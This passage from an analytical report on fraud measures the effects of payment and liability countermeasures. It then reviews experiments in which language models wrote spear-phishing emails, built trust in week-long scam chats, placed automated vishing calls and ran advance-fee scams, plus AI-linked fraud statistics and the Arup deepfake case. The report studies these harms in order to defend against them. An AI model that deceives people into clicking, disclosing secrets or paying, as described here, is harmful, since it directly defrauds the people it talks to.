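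| After an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next order went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next order went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but hardly affected the share that appeared to stop taking cards. For medicines, that share was lower after a complaint, at 13 percent compared with 18 percent. For software, it was 38 percent compared with 18 percent, although the 38 percent represents only six of 16 accounts. A failed order could also mean that the seller had recognised the researchers.

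The researchers' other evidence shows a larger effect on software. From November 2011 one large manufacturer complained about every organisation selling its programs, and again whenever one found a new bank. One organisation told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another way to take payments. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software organisations had closed, but two had kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products and selling other companies' software.

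Medicines were more profitable, and the complaints covered fewer sellers. Changing banks still hurt sellers, because it took weeks and often meant losing more than $1 million that the old bank had held back against refunds. One advertiser wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm". To keep out investigators, some sellers began telephoning first-time customers or asking for a copy of their photo ID. These checks also put off real customers, and one advertiser said only about a tenth of his orders were going through. Other sellers hid what they sold by using false product codes. In 2010 about 90 percent of the medicine payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 around 70 percent carried a false one, such as groceries or cosmetics.

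The study counts accounts and orders, not total sales, and it stops in 2012. The contest continued after that, and in 2016 McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Some sellers tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin, but at least for software these replacements seem to have failed, because customers wanted to pay by card. The result may not carry over to frauds whose victims will pay by other means.

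British card records cover a longer period and concern outright theft. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, as more countries adopted the chip, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Banks also began asking online shoppers for one-time passcodes. Between 2016 and 2025 the average loss per case of remote fraud using stolen card details fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million. Total losses from this fraud hardly changed in cash terms, so they fell by more than a quarter after inflation. Fraud on all cards also fell by about a third as a share of spending, so the improvement passes the first two checks. Some criminals adapted by tricking customers into reading out their passcodes. Others persuaded victims to make bank transfers themselves, and recorded losses from these rose from £421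 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025.

### Do Not Call and signed calls

The US Do Not Call registry opened in 2003 and worked well against lawful sellers, who have to check their lists against it and risk a penalty for each forbidden call. In a Harris poll in January 2004, 92 percent of those who had registered said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls. By September 2025 the registry held more than 258 million numbers, according to the FTC.

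Like the CAN-SPAM Act, the registry does little to deter criminals. It may also make an unexpected sales call more likely to be fraudulent. For example, if a household gets 27 lawful and three fraudulent sales calls a month, and the registry stops 24 of the lawful ones, the fraudulent share rises from 10% to 50%. People who know this can hang up on every sales call, which may protect them somewhat, but nobody has measured the effect.

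Caller-number authentication targets criminals more directly. Since June 2021, large American telephone companies have had to digitally sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks. The signature shows the receiving company how sure the originating company is that the caller may use the number displayed. Older equipment strips out the signature, and many calls from abroad arrive with only the weakest kind. As with email authentication, a verified sender may still be dishonest, because a swindler can rent a real American number and get the strongest signature.

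Complaints about unwanted calls fell 48 percent, from about 5 million in the year to September 2021 to 2.6 million in the year to September 2025, according to the FTC. Authentication may not explain the drop, because complaints about illegal robocalls had peaked in 2017, four years before the authentication rule (Orrick, *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry*, 2026). Complaints of all kinds also rose again in 2025. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* states that the agency does not verify complaints and that they are not a survey.

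Other series show no similar fall. YouMail's estimates of all robocalls, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders, stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. Losses reported to the FTC from frauds that began with a phone call rose faster than inflation, from about $700 million in 2021 to about $950 million in 2024. Reported losses from frauds that began with a text message grew about fivefold between 2020 and 2024, to $470 million, so some offenders may have switched from calls to texts. Authentication may have made unwanted calls less of a nuisance and easier to trace, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the money lost to fraud.

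### Making British banks pay

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a swindler tricks a customer into sending money. The customer's bank normally has to refund up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. Previously, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but receiving banks generally paid nothing and so had less reason to look for swindlers among their own customers.

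The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned an outside evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). It used monthly data collected from firms that handle 95 percent of payments over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. After allowing for a regular summer peak, it found that monthly losses in the first year of the rule were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall in losses slightly larger. More money was also passing through the system, and fraud per £1 million sent fell by 36 percent, from £181 to £116.

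Every firm came under the rule on the same day, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics compared the firms with one another. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 percent at most. The worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much fraud as the best, relative to their payments. Bad luck can hardly explain a gap that wide, although it partly explains why the worst performers in any year tend to improve the next. Managers also described decisions they had taken because of the rule. One firm that had not signed the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new monitoring and payment holds.

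Banks' loss figures seem to contradict the evaluation. UK Finance reported that losses from authorised fraud rose 19 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, up 22 percent on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Those growth rates imply losses of about £317 million in the second half of 2025, so losses had stopped rising by early 2026, but they remained higher than before the rule.

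Most of the disagreement probably arises because the two sources date cases differently. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, and Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sent the money. Victims of investment scams can take up to 18 months on average to recognise them, according to data from a firm that handles such claims. Many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 must therefore have begun before the rule. UK Finance also includes businesses and payments abroad.

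The evaluation has the opposite weakness. To compare like with like, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. If swindlers moved from quick impersonation scams to slow investment scams, the evaluation would show a fall even if total losses stayed the same. The bank figures show such a shift in 2025, when losses to impersonation and false invoices were mostly at their lowest since 2020, while investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams all reached record highs. Delayed reporting cannot easily explain the record £118 million lost to purchase scams, because victims usually notice them when the goods fail to arrive.

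Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on payments abroad had been stable for several years, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since 2023 and the evaluation's main figure already includes many of them. If the rule caused the whole increase in losses on payments abroad, that increase offset more than half of the £73 million reduction.

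The Crime Survey for England and Wales offers only a limited independent check, because it counts incidents and not losses. It shows no clear fall in the kinds of fraud that depend on persuasion. Frontier Economics found that scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, then rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of small purchase scams. The rule probably reduced the kinds of domestic fraud that are reported quickly, but it is still uncertain whether it reduced fraud by persuasion as a whole.

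### Careless customers, slower payments and the bill

Critics of compulsory refunds had warned that customers would take less care or invent scams to claim the money. In the first 18 months, firms rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, according to PSR (2026). This is weak evidence that customers remained careful, since banks told Frontier Economics that the rule on carelessness was hard to apply. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that refunds made customers less careful, since only 24 percent of people in a January 2025 survey knew about them. This could change as more people hear of the rule. Firms rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value as false, though some suspected more than they could prove.

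Banks now question or delay more payments, mainly those that look risky. Use of Faster Payments has kept growing, which suggests that the delays have not driven many people away, but that growth does not measure how many honest payments banks held up. The benefit to victims is clearer, since banks refunded 65 percent of all losses from this fraud, up from 54 percent. The PSR's higher figure of 88 percent excludes losses that the rule does not cover.

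Frontier Economics estimated that extra prevention and administration cost £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. The net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million after adding an estimated £18 million for scams not yet reported and subtracting the £39 million increase in fraud on payments abroad. The evaluators still judged the rule worthwhile because they expected fraud would otherwise have grown, but they could not say by how much. Three firms faced much higher refund costs for their size, in one case equal to 2.6 percent of revenue.

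Banks object that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. UK Finance says that 66 percent of these cases start online and another 17 percent through telephone networks. The rule gives the owner of a social network no reason to reject a swindler's advertisement. The PSR plans a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

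Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, puts less of the loss on banks. It gives banks and telephone companies specific duties, such as alerting customers to large withdrawals and blocking suspicious text messages. A bank that fails in its duties pays for the loss. If only the telephone company failed, it pays, and if neither did, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which victims give away their login details on a fake site, but not payments victims make themselves.

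Reported scam losses in Singapore reached about S$1.1 billion in 2024, including one cryptocurrency theft of S$125 million. In the first half of 2025, losses were S$456 million, 13 percent less than a year earlier, and the number of cases fell by about a quarter. The framework cannot explain much of the decline, because most of the money goes to frauds it does not cover. Singapore was also using other measures. From July 2025, for example, police could order banks to restrict the account of someone who refused to believe they were being defrauded.

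Australia had a larger fall without compulsory refunds. Its National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to share reports among banks, telephone companies, online platforms and the police, and to take down fake investment sites. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, a drop of about a third before adjusting for inflation. The number of reports rose by almost a fifth in 2023, so a decline in reporting does not explain the first year's fall in losses. A worldwide decline in fraud is also an unlikely explanation, because losses reported to the FBI rose by 61 percent over the same two years.

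But the centre was open for only half of 2023, and banks were introducing their own payment delays and limits on transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. No study has separated these effects. The fall may also have been partly temporary. Losses reported to Scamwatch, one of the services behind the national total, were about a quarter higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, too late to have caused the earlier fall. It lets the government impose duties on banks, telephone companies and platforms, with fines of around A$50 million.

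The European Union is combining these approaches. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the name on a transfer matches the account. In November 2025 negotiators agreed that banks should refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. An online platform would have to repay the bank if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. These liability rules will not apply before 2027, so nobody can yet compare fraud before and after them. As a baseline, the Payments Association (2026) cites official European figures of €2.5 billion in fraudulent credit transfers, with €2.2 billion in losses.

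### How long it took

The dates below are approximate, since nobody recorded when most of these frauds became common.

| Fraud | Common or first recorded | Measure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket shops | 1877 | Exchanges' control of prices, 1905; federal law, 1909 | 28–32 |
| Forged telegraph money orders | 1891 | Confirming telegram, 1895 | 4 |
| Counterfeit software sold by spam | 2005 | Complaints to card companies, 2011 | 6 |
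| Robocalls with false numbers | Late 2000s | Authentication, 2021; no clear effect on losses | More than 12 |
| Tax-impostor calls | 2013 | Raids, 2016 | 3 |
| Business email compromise | 2013 | None shown to have reduced losses | More than 12 |
| Authorised fraud on British bank customers | 2016 | Compulsory refunds, 2024 | 8 |

An average of these times would be too short, because it would leave out the frauds that nobody has yet reduced. Most of the shorter delays were at organisations that were losing their own money or sales and could act without a new law. The Post Office paid for forged orders itself, and the software manufacturer needed only a test purchase and a complaint. Western Union earned money from bucket shops, and telephone companies from robocalls, so neither had the same reason to act quickly. By 2016 British consumer groups were asking for banks to share the losses from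 authorised fraud, but banks did not have to do so until 2024.

Payment measures have the best evidence of reducing a particular fraud. The software complaints shut down most of a trade, chips nearly ended one kind of card fraud in Britain, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule nearly ended recovery rooms for a time. In each case offenders could still reach people but found it much harder to get their money. The effect on total fraud is less certain, because each measure blocked one way of paying and offenders could look for another. Slower payment is also a drawback, and it helped end the confirming telegram.

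Liability rules come second. They can cover many payment methods at once and let banks find the cheapest defence, but the best evidence for them covers only one country for one year. Raids work fastest. The 2016 arrests suppressed one scam script for years, but a similar fraud soon replaced it. The evidence is weakest for measures meant to stop fraudsters from reaching people. Do Not Call stopped many lawful calls, but neither it nor authentication has clearly reduced what people lose. McColo's closure reduced spam, but the spam returned within months.

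## Experiments with AI-written and AI-spoken fraud

The countermeasures with the best record stop money from reaching offenders, but generative AI mostly helps offenders at earlier steps, when they look for victims, contact them and win their trust. Researchers can test those steps by giving AI and people the same task. They can't ethically defraud anyone, so they measure something that comes before a loss, such as a click, a disclosed secret or a score on a trust questionnaire.

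### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, or phishing tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The first group received an ordinary phishing email. Everyone in the second received the same email, written by human experts. For the third, software looked up each person online and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote them a personal email. The fourth group's emails came from the same software, but a person could correct them before they were sent.

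The ordinary email got 12 percent of its recipients to click on the link, and the other three got 54, 54 and 56 percent. That gap is too large to be chance, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and the experts could differ by 30 points in either direction. The difference in cost is clearer. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the software did it for about four cents. The trial was published in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), but the click rates come from 2024 models.

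*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of the university's security training. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware wrote personalized emails to staff who had some public information online. A senior researcher wrote the emails to 100 of these staff, chosen at random, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

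The reported click rates were 10 percent for the AI's personal emails and about 4 percent for the generic ones. This comparison mixes different people, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who clicked on them less often. A fairer comparison uses only staff with public information:

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
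| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

Among these people, the AI's personal emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, compared with the 2.7 times the paper reports. Some of that difference may come from the emails' topics rather than personalisation, since the personal emails were mostly about academic work such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were a password notice and a survey invitation. Personalisation barely raised clicks among the third of staff with the most public information, perhaps because the models turned long profiles into vague messages. About 6 percent of these staff clicked on the AI's personal emails and 5 to 6 percent on the generic ones.

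*AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the trial, says in one place that the AI's personalized emails did three times as well as generic ones, and in another that they did 2.4 times as well. In the paper, it was the researcher's emails that did 2.4 times as well as the AI's. BIFOLD also argues that the true effect is probably larger, because the university had trained its staff and warned them of a phishing exercise, and because the models were simple.

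Better models would probably have narrowed the researcher's lead. SecurityWeek reports that in tests by the security company Hoxhunt, AI was 31 percent less effective than human experts at getting clicks in 2023, and 24 percent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat, but Heiding and colleagues also saw AI improve, judging that a quarter of AI-written emails needed no changes in 2023 and 71 percent in 2024.

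Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective or whether younger people would have clicked less often. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, said a real scammer had recently persuaded him to pay, but his bank declined the payment.

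Several steps separate a click on a phishing link from a financial loss. In a 2014 Google study of phishing pages, about 14 percent of visitors filled in the page. At that rate, a hundred of the personal emails the AI wrote in the German trial would have produced one or two passwords, and the offender would still have had to get money out of an account.

Some researchers measure reactions that are even further from an actual loss. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people said whether they would open a link if they were in a hypothetical situation. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-written emails less suspicious than phishing emails from an industry collection. Such a collection may contain mostly emails that somebody recognised as phishing, which would make it easier for the AI-written emails to seem less suspicious.

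### A week of conversation

Romance and investment scams depend on long conversations, so AI could save their operators far more labour than it saves phishers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, mostly low-level workers whom gangs had trafficked. In one operation in Myanmar, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff contacted victims and built their trust. Once a victim seemed ready to invest, these workers had to pass the victim to senior staff, who extracted the money.

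From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day to translate, improve their style or draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. The gangs also considered the final stage too important to automate, since one mistake could waste weeks of work.

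Gressel and colleagues then tested the trust-building stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation. At the end, the volunteers rated their trust in the AI higher than their trust in the employee. They also sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

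On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers (ten people) and the human persuaded 18 percent (four people). This is weaker evidence than the trust scores, because the six-person gap could be partly luck and the partners recommended different apps. The human partners also weren't real scammers, who have months of practice and may be beaten if they fail.

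The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A real scammer's targets are free to stop, and most of them probably do so early on. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The experiment makes it likely that AI could do much of the work of the 87 percent, but it didn't test what the senior staff do. If a gang automated only the conversations, it might soon have more willing investors than its senior staff could handle.

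### Cloned voices and automated calls

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), participants heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. They mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). When they judged whether a single recording was real or AI-generated, they were right about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

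Nobody in these tests asked the listeners for money. A mother who gets a fraudulent call imitating her son may know his voice much better than a listener knows a voice from a short recording. But she may also be frightened, while the listeners could concentrate on the sound.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested a system that held whole telephone conversations. It turned the other person's speech into text, had the model GPT-4-Turbo compose an answer, and read the answer out in a synthetic voice. The system called 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company, and 52 percent of them revealed sensitive information. The share was 77 percent among people who had received no warning and 33 percent among those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

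The information was fictitious, so the participants had little reason to protect it, and real employees might be more careful. The trial also had no human callers for comparison. Its evidence on warnings is better, because all four groups faced the same artificial situation, but the participants read the warning just before the call, while a bank's customer may have read one months ago.

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang (2024) had voice agents attempt common scams from start to finish, using conversation and simple software tools. The agents could carry out the necessary actions, which shows that such scams are feasible, but not how many people would fall for them.

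### Newer models

Most of these trials used models from 2024 or early 2025, and the large German trial used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Models have improved greatly since then, so the click rates are weak evidence of what the best current models could achieve.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten models that were current in November 2026. Each played a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in online marketplaces. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. xAI's Grok refused every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 obtained payment in 25 of 120 conversations and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 99.

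Squire had told all the buyers to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery. The most guarded of the four kinds of buyer, who wanted evidence of the seller's identity, paid in only 21 percent of the conversations that went ahead, while the other three kinds paid in about 90 percent. The experiment therefore shows which models will run such a scam and how little it costs, but not how often people would pay.

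Other recent experiments tested persuasion on people but did not involve fraud. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI outperformed skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters. Three of the four experiments concerned opinions on British policy, and the fourth concerned real-money donations to a charity.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a different result. In its experiment, 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person made no difference to what they gave. An adviser may have less effect than someone trying to persuade, as a scammer would be. Neither experiment shows how readily people would send large sums to a stranger.

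### When answering a reply costs almost nothing

In the earlier example of Herley's profit formula, one person in a thousand would eventually pay, and each reply from someone who would never pay cost the swindler $20. He broke even when about 9 percent of such people replied. If AI cuts the cost to $0.20, the break-even share rises to about 900 percent. Since no more than 100 percent can reply, he would profit even if everyone replied and he answered them all.

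A cost of $0.20 is realistic for a short conversation. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyer's side. Longer conversations cost more. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes software that poses as victims to keep scammers talking. The model cost about $73 a month for 37 invented victims, or $2 each.

The example of 100,000 letters shows how cheap replies could change tactics:

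| | Crude letter mentioning Nigeria | Believable letter |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | 60 | 90 |
| Money taken | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Profit if each useless reply costs $20 | About $100,000 | A loss of about $60,000 |
| Profit if each useless reply costs $0.20 | About $119,800 | About $177,600 |

The new cost makes the believable letter a better choice for the swindler than the crude one, which did better at the old cost. So the formula predicts fewer absurd first messages and more long conversations with people who may never pay.

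It also predicts that swindlers will spend this kind of attention on smaller sums. If everyone in this example replied, each victim would have to cover the cost of 999 useless replies. To break even, the swindler would need to take about $20,000 from each victim at $20 a reply, but only about $200 at $0.20 a reply.

In the example, cutting the cost of a reply by a factor of 100 raises victims' losses by only half, from $120,000 to $180,000. After that, cheaper AI hardly matters, because the swindler spends only about $2,400 on useless replies, and getting them free would raise his profit by little more than 1 percent. A bank that blocked half of the payments would cost him $90,000.

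More persuasive AI could still increase losses by convincing people who would otherwise never have paid. A gang with cheap labour could also write to many more people. But other gangs can do the same, and they compete for the same people's attention and savings. A victim can lose their savings only once, and someone who hears from ten swindlers a week may stop answering strangers.

Collecting the money is another limit. Swindlers often route it through money mules, people who let others use their bank accounts. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that gangs recruit mules with job offers or romance scams, and that many mules do not know what the account is for. AI could help with recruitment, but a bank can close an account after one complaint, so a swindler risks losing the account whenever he gives out its details. Even if conversation is free and he can answer everyone,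 he still has reason to screen people before he asks them to pay.

Heiding and colleagues' estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable is also uncertain, because they had no good figure for how often a click leads to money. They instead used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, from 0.6 to 7.9 percent. Depending on the rate, a phisher working at Russian wages would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover the cost of developing the system. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

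### AI that detects scams, warns victims or wastes scammers' time

The same models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97 percent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 15 percent chance of flagging none of them. Most of the phishing emails also came from the researchers' own software. On ordinary phishing emails from online databases, the detection rate was 81 percent.

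Existing filters may do much worse. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it caught one. Scams conducted through friendly conversation are also hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues tried three companies' moderation tools on simulated chats. Meta's tool flagged 98 percent of the tax scams, but none of the three identified a romance scam, because each message looked harmless on its own. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment.

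AI can also advise people who are about to invest. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared advice from seven models with advice from 1,201 members of the public on the same investments. The models warned about fraud more consistently, even when the investor was keen to go ahead. The study did not test trained bank staff or measure whether investors would follow the warnings. Some victims refuse to believe they are being defrauded, which is partly why Singapore's police needed the power to restrict accounts.

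*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to measuring the victim's decision. In a simulated phone scam, people who had help from an AI system became more suspicious than people in the control groups. Suspicion should make some people hang up, but the victims of the tax impostors and of Gould's reloaders often had doubts too, and kept paying out of fear or in the hope of recovering earlier losses.

Other systems try to make useless replies expensive for scammers again. The software in *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) gives automated scammers tasks that use up tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. In simple versions, fifty rounds consumed about 1.3 million tokens, roughly 2,400 times as many as a single ordinary reply. At the prices quoted in *Victim as a Service*, that would cost the scammer roughly $0.80 to $3.30.

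This would make a conversation cost much more than $0.20, but probably not enough to stop the fraud. In the example with the believable letter, useless replies would have to cost the swindler about $15 each to eliminate his profit. Defenders could instead flood him with replies, but even if each conversation cost him $3.30, it would take about 55,000 of them to use up the $180,000 he took. He could also limit how much his software spends on each person.

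Fake victims may be more useful for finding out where the money goes. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* proposes keeping a scammer engaged until he reveals details of his operation. If these include a mule account, the bank can close it before a real victim pays into it. The savings would depend on how quickly the bank acts and how easily the gang finds another account.

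## AI in recorded fraud cases

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to include a separate count of complaints that mention AI. It lists 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2 percent of the year's complaints and about 4 percent of its losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, about 7 percent of all reported investment fraud losses. There is no earlier figure, so the count can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

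### What a mention of AI measures

IC3 tags a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, whether or not there is evidence that the offender used AI.

The count misses cases in which the victim didn't notice AI. Someone may see that a celebrity's lips don't match the words in an advertisement, but has no way to know that a stranger used a chatbot to write friendly messages. People over 60 filed 20 percent of all complaints but only 14 percent of the AI-tagged ones. They may have encountered AI less often or been less likely to recognise it.

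The count is too high to the extent that victims mention AI that the offender never used. A fake investment site may promise profits from an "AI trading bot" but only display invented numbers, and the victim would still mention the bot in a complaint. A grandmother who sent money to a sobbing caller may conclude that he cloned her grandson's voice, although callers fooled grandparents by posing as their grandchildren long before voice cloning existed.

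Nobody has measured either error, but the possible undercount is much larger. If half of the tagged investment losses involved AI only as a sales pitch, the total for AI-tagged losses would fall to about $577 million. If offenders had secretly used AI in half of the other investment losses, it would rise to about $4.9 billion, or 23 percent of all losses reported to IC3. The FBI interprets the gap between the $632 million in tagged investment losses and the $8.6 billion in total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would also exist if most of those frauds had not used AI.

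Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much money people lost because of AI, since many of the victims might have paid without it.

### Do victims lose more when AI is involved?

The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-tagged complaint and $39,000 per complaint of cyber-enabled fraud, the FBI's term for fraud that uses the internet or other technology. These averages seem to suggest that AI makes no difference to the size of a loss, but they cover different things. The AI-tagged complaints include phishing, harassment and data breaches, which the fraud total leaves out, and about 40 percent of them do not appear under any crime type in the FBI's tables. Counting only the types that make up the fraud total gives a fairer comparison:

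| Type of fraud | AI-tagged complaints | Average loss, AI-tagged | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,000 | $15,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Technical support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |
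| All cyber-enabled fraud | 9,983 | $75,000 | $39,000 |

On this basis, the average loss in AI-tagged complaints is almost twice as high, mostly because investment fraud, where losses are large, makes up 44 percent of AI-tagged fraud complaints but only 16 percent of all fraud complaints. If each AI-tagged complaint had involved the usual loss for its type, the average would have been about $62,000. The actual average is about a fifth higher.

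AI may have helped offenders take that extra fifth. But offenders may save their best tools for richer targets, and people who lost a lot may write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. In romance and technical-support fraud, the AI-tagged losses were smaller than usual. The business email compromise figure is especially fragile, because a single $25 million loss would nearly double the total for all 135 complaints.

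### Arup's fifteen transfers

The engineering firm Arup lost a sum of that size in Hong Kong in January 2024. In the middle of that month, a finance employee received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), he was suspicious at first but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* reported from a police briefing that everyone else on the call was fake.

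According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, the police believe the offenders made the video beforehand from footage and recordings they had found online, so the employee could not have had a real conversation with anyone in it. The Standard reports that the fake officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The offenders then sent further orders by instant message. They also used emails and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable.

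The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The transfers totalled HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), an average of US$1.7 million each. Staff discovered the fraud only when they contacted headquarters, according to a Macao government warning to local businesses. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

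Arup gave no details of its payment rules when it confirmed the loss, so one can only infer from these events which checks failed:

- **Confirming the order.** The employee apparently took the video call as confirmation of the message, but the people who sent the message had also arranged the call. The Post Office's confirming telegram was safer because the paying office contacted the office of issue itself. Ringing the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would have done the same job.
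- **A second approval.** Either nobody else had to approve the transfers, or whoever did failed to stop them. Police said the offenders had told other employees to attend the meeting too, so a second approver could have seen the same fake video.
- **A delay for new accounts.** If Arup had never paid these five accounts before, holding the first payment to each would have given someone time to ask about it.
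- **A limit on the total.** Neither Arup nor its bank stopped a run of large payments that continued for a week.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), because nobody had broken into the company's systems. He later spent about 45 minutes making a deepfake of himself with free software and found the result unconvincing.

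The fake video probably overcame the employee's doubts about the message, so AI may have been decisive. But a fraud this large is possible without AI. Rimasauskas took more than four times as much from Google and Facebook with emails and forged invoices.

Such cases were also rare at the time. The legislator had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in early 2024. The police, who had counted these cases separately since 2023, had recorded three by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup case. In another, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans totalling HK$200,000. In the third, an employee of a trading company was told to send nearly HK$4 million after a video call with a fake boss. The police would have missed victims who never realised that a video was fake, but a tenfold rise means little when the starting number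 is so small.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 offenders used much the same method on the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. On 24 March the director received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, about a company restructuring. A supposed lawyer then telephoned and had him sign a confidentiality agreement.
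2. On 25 March he joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others.
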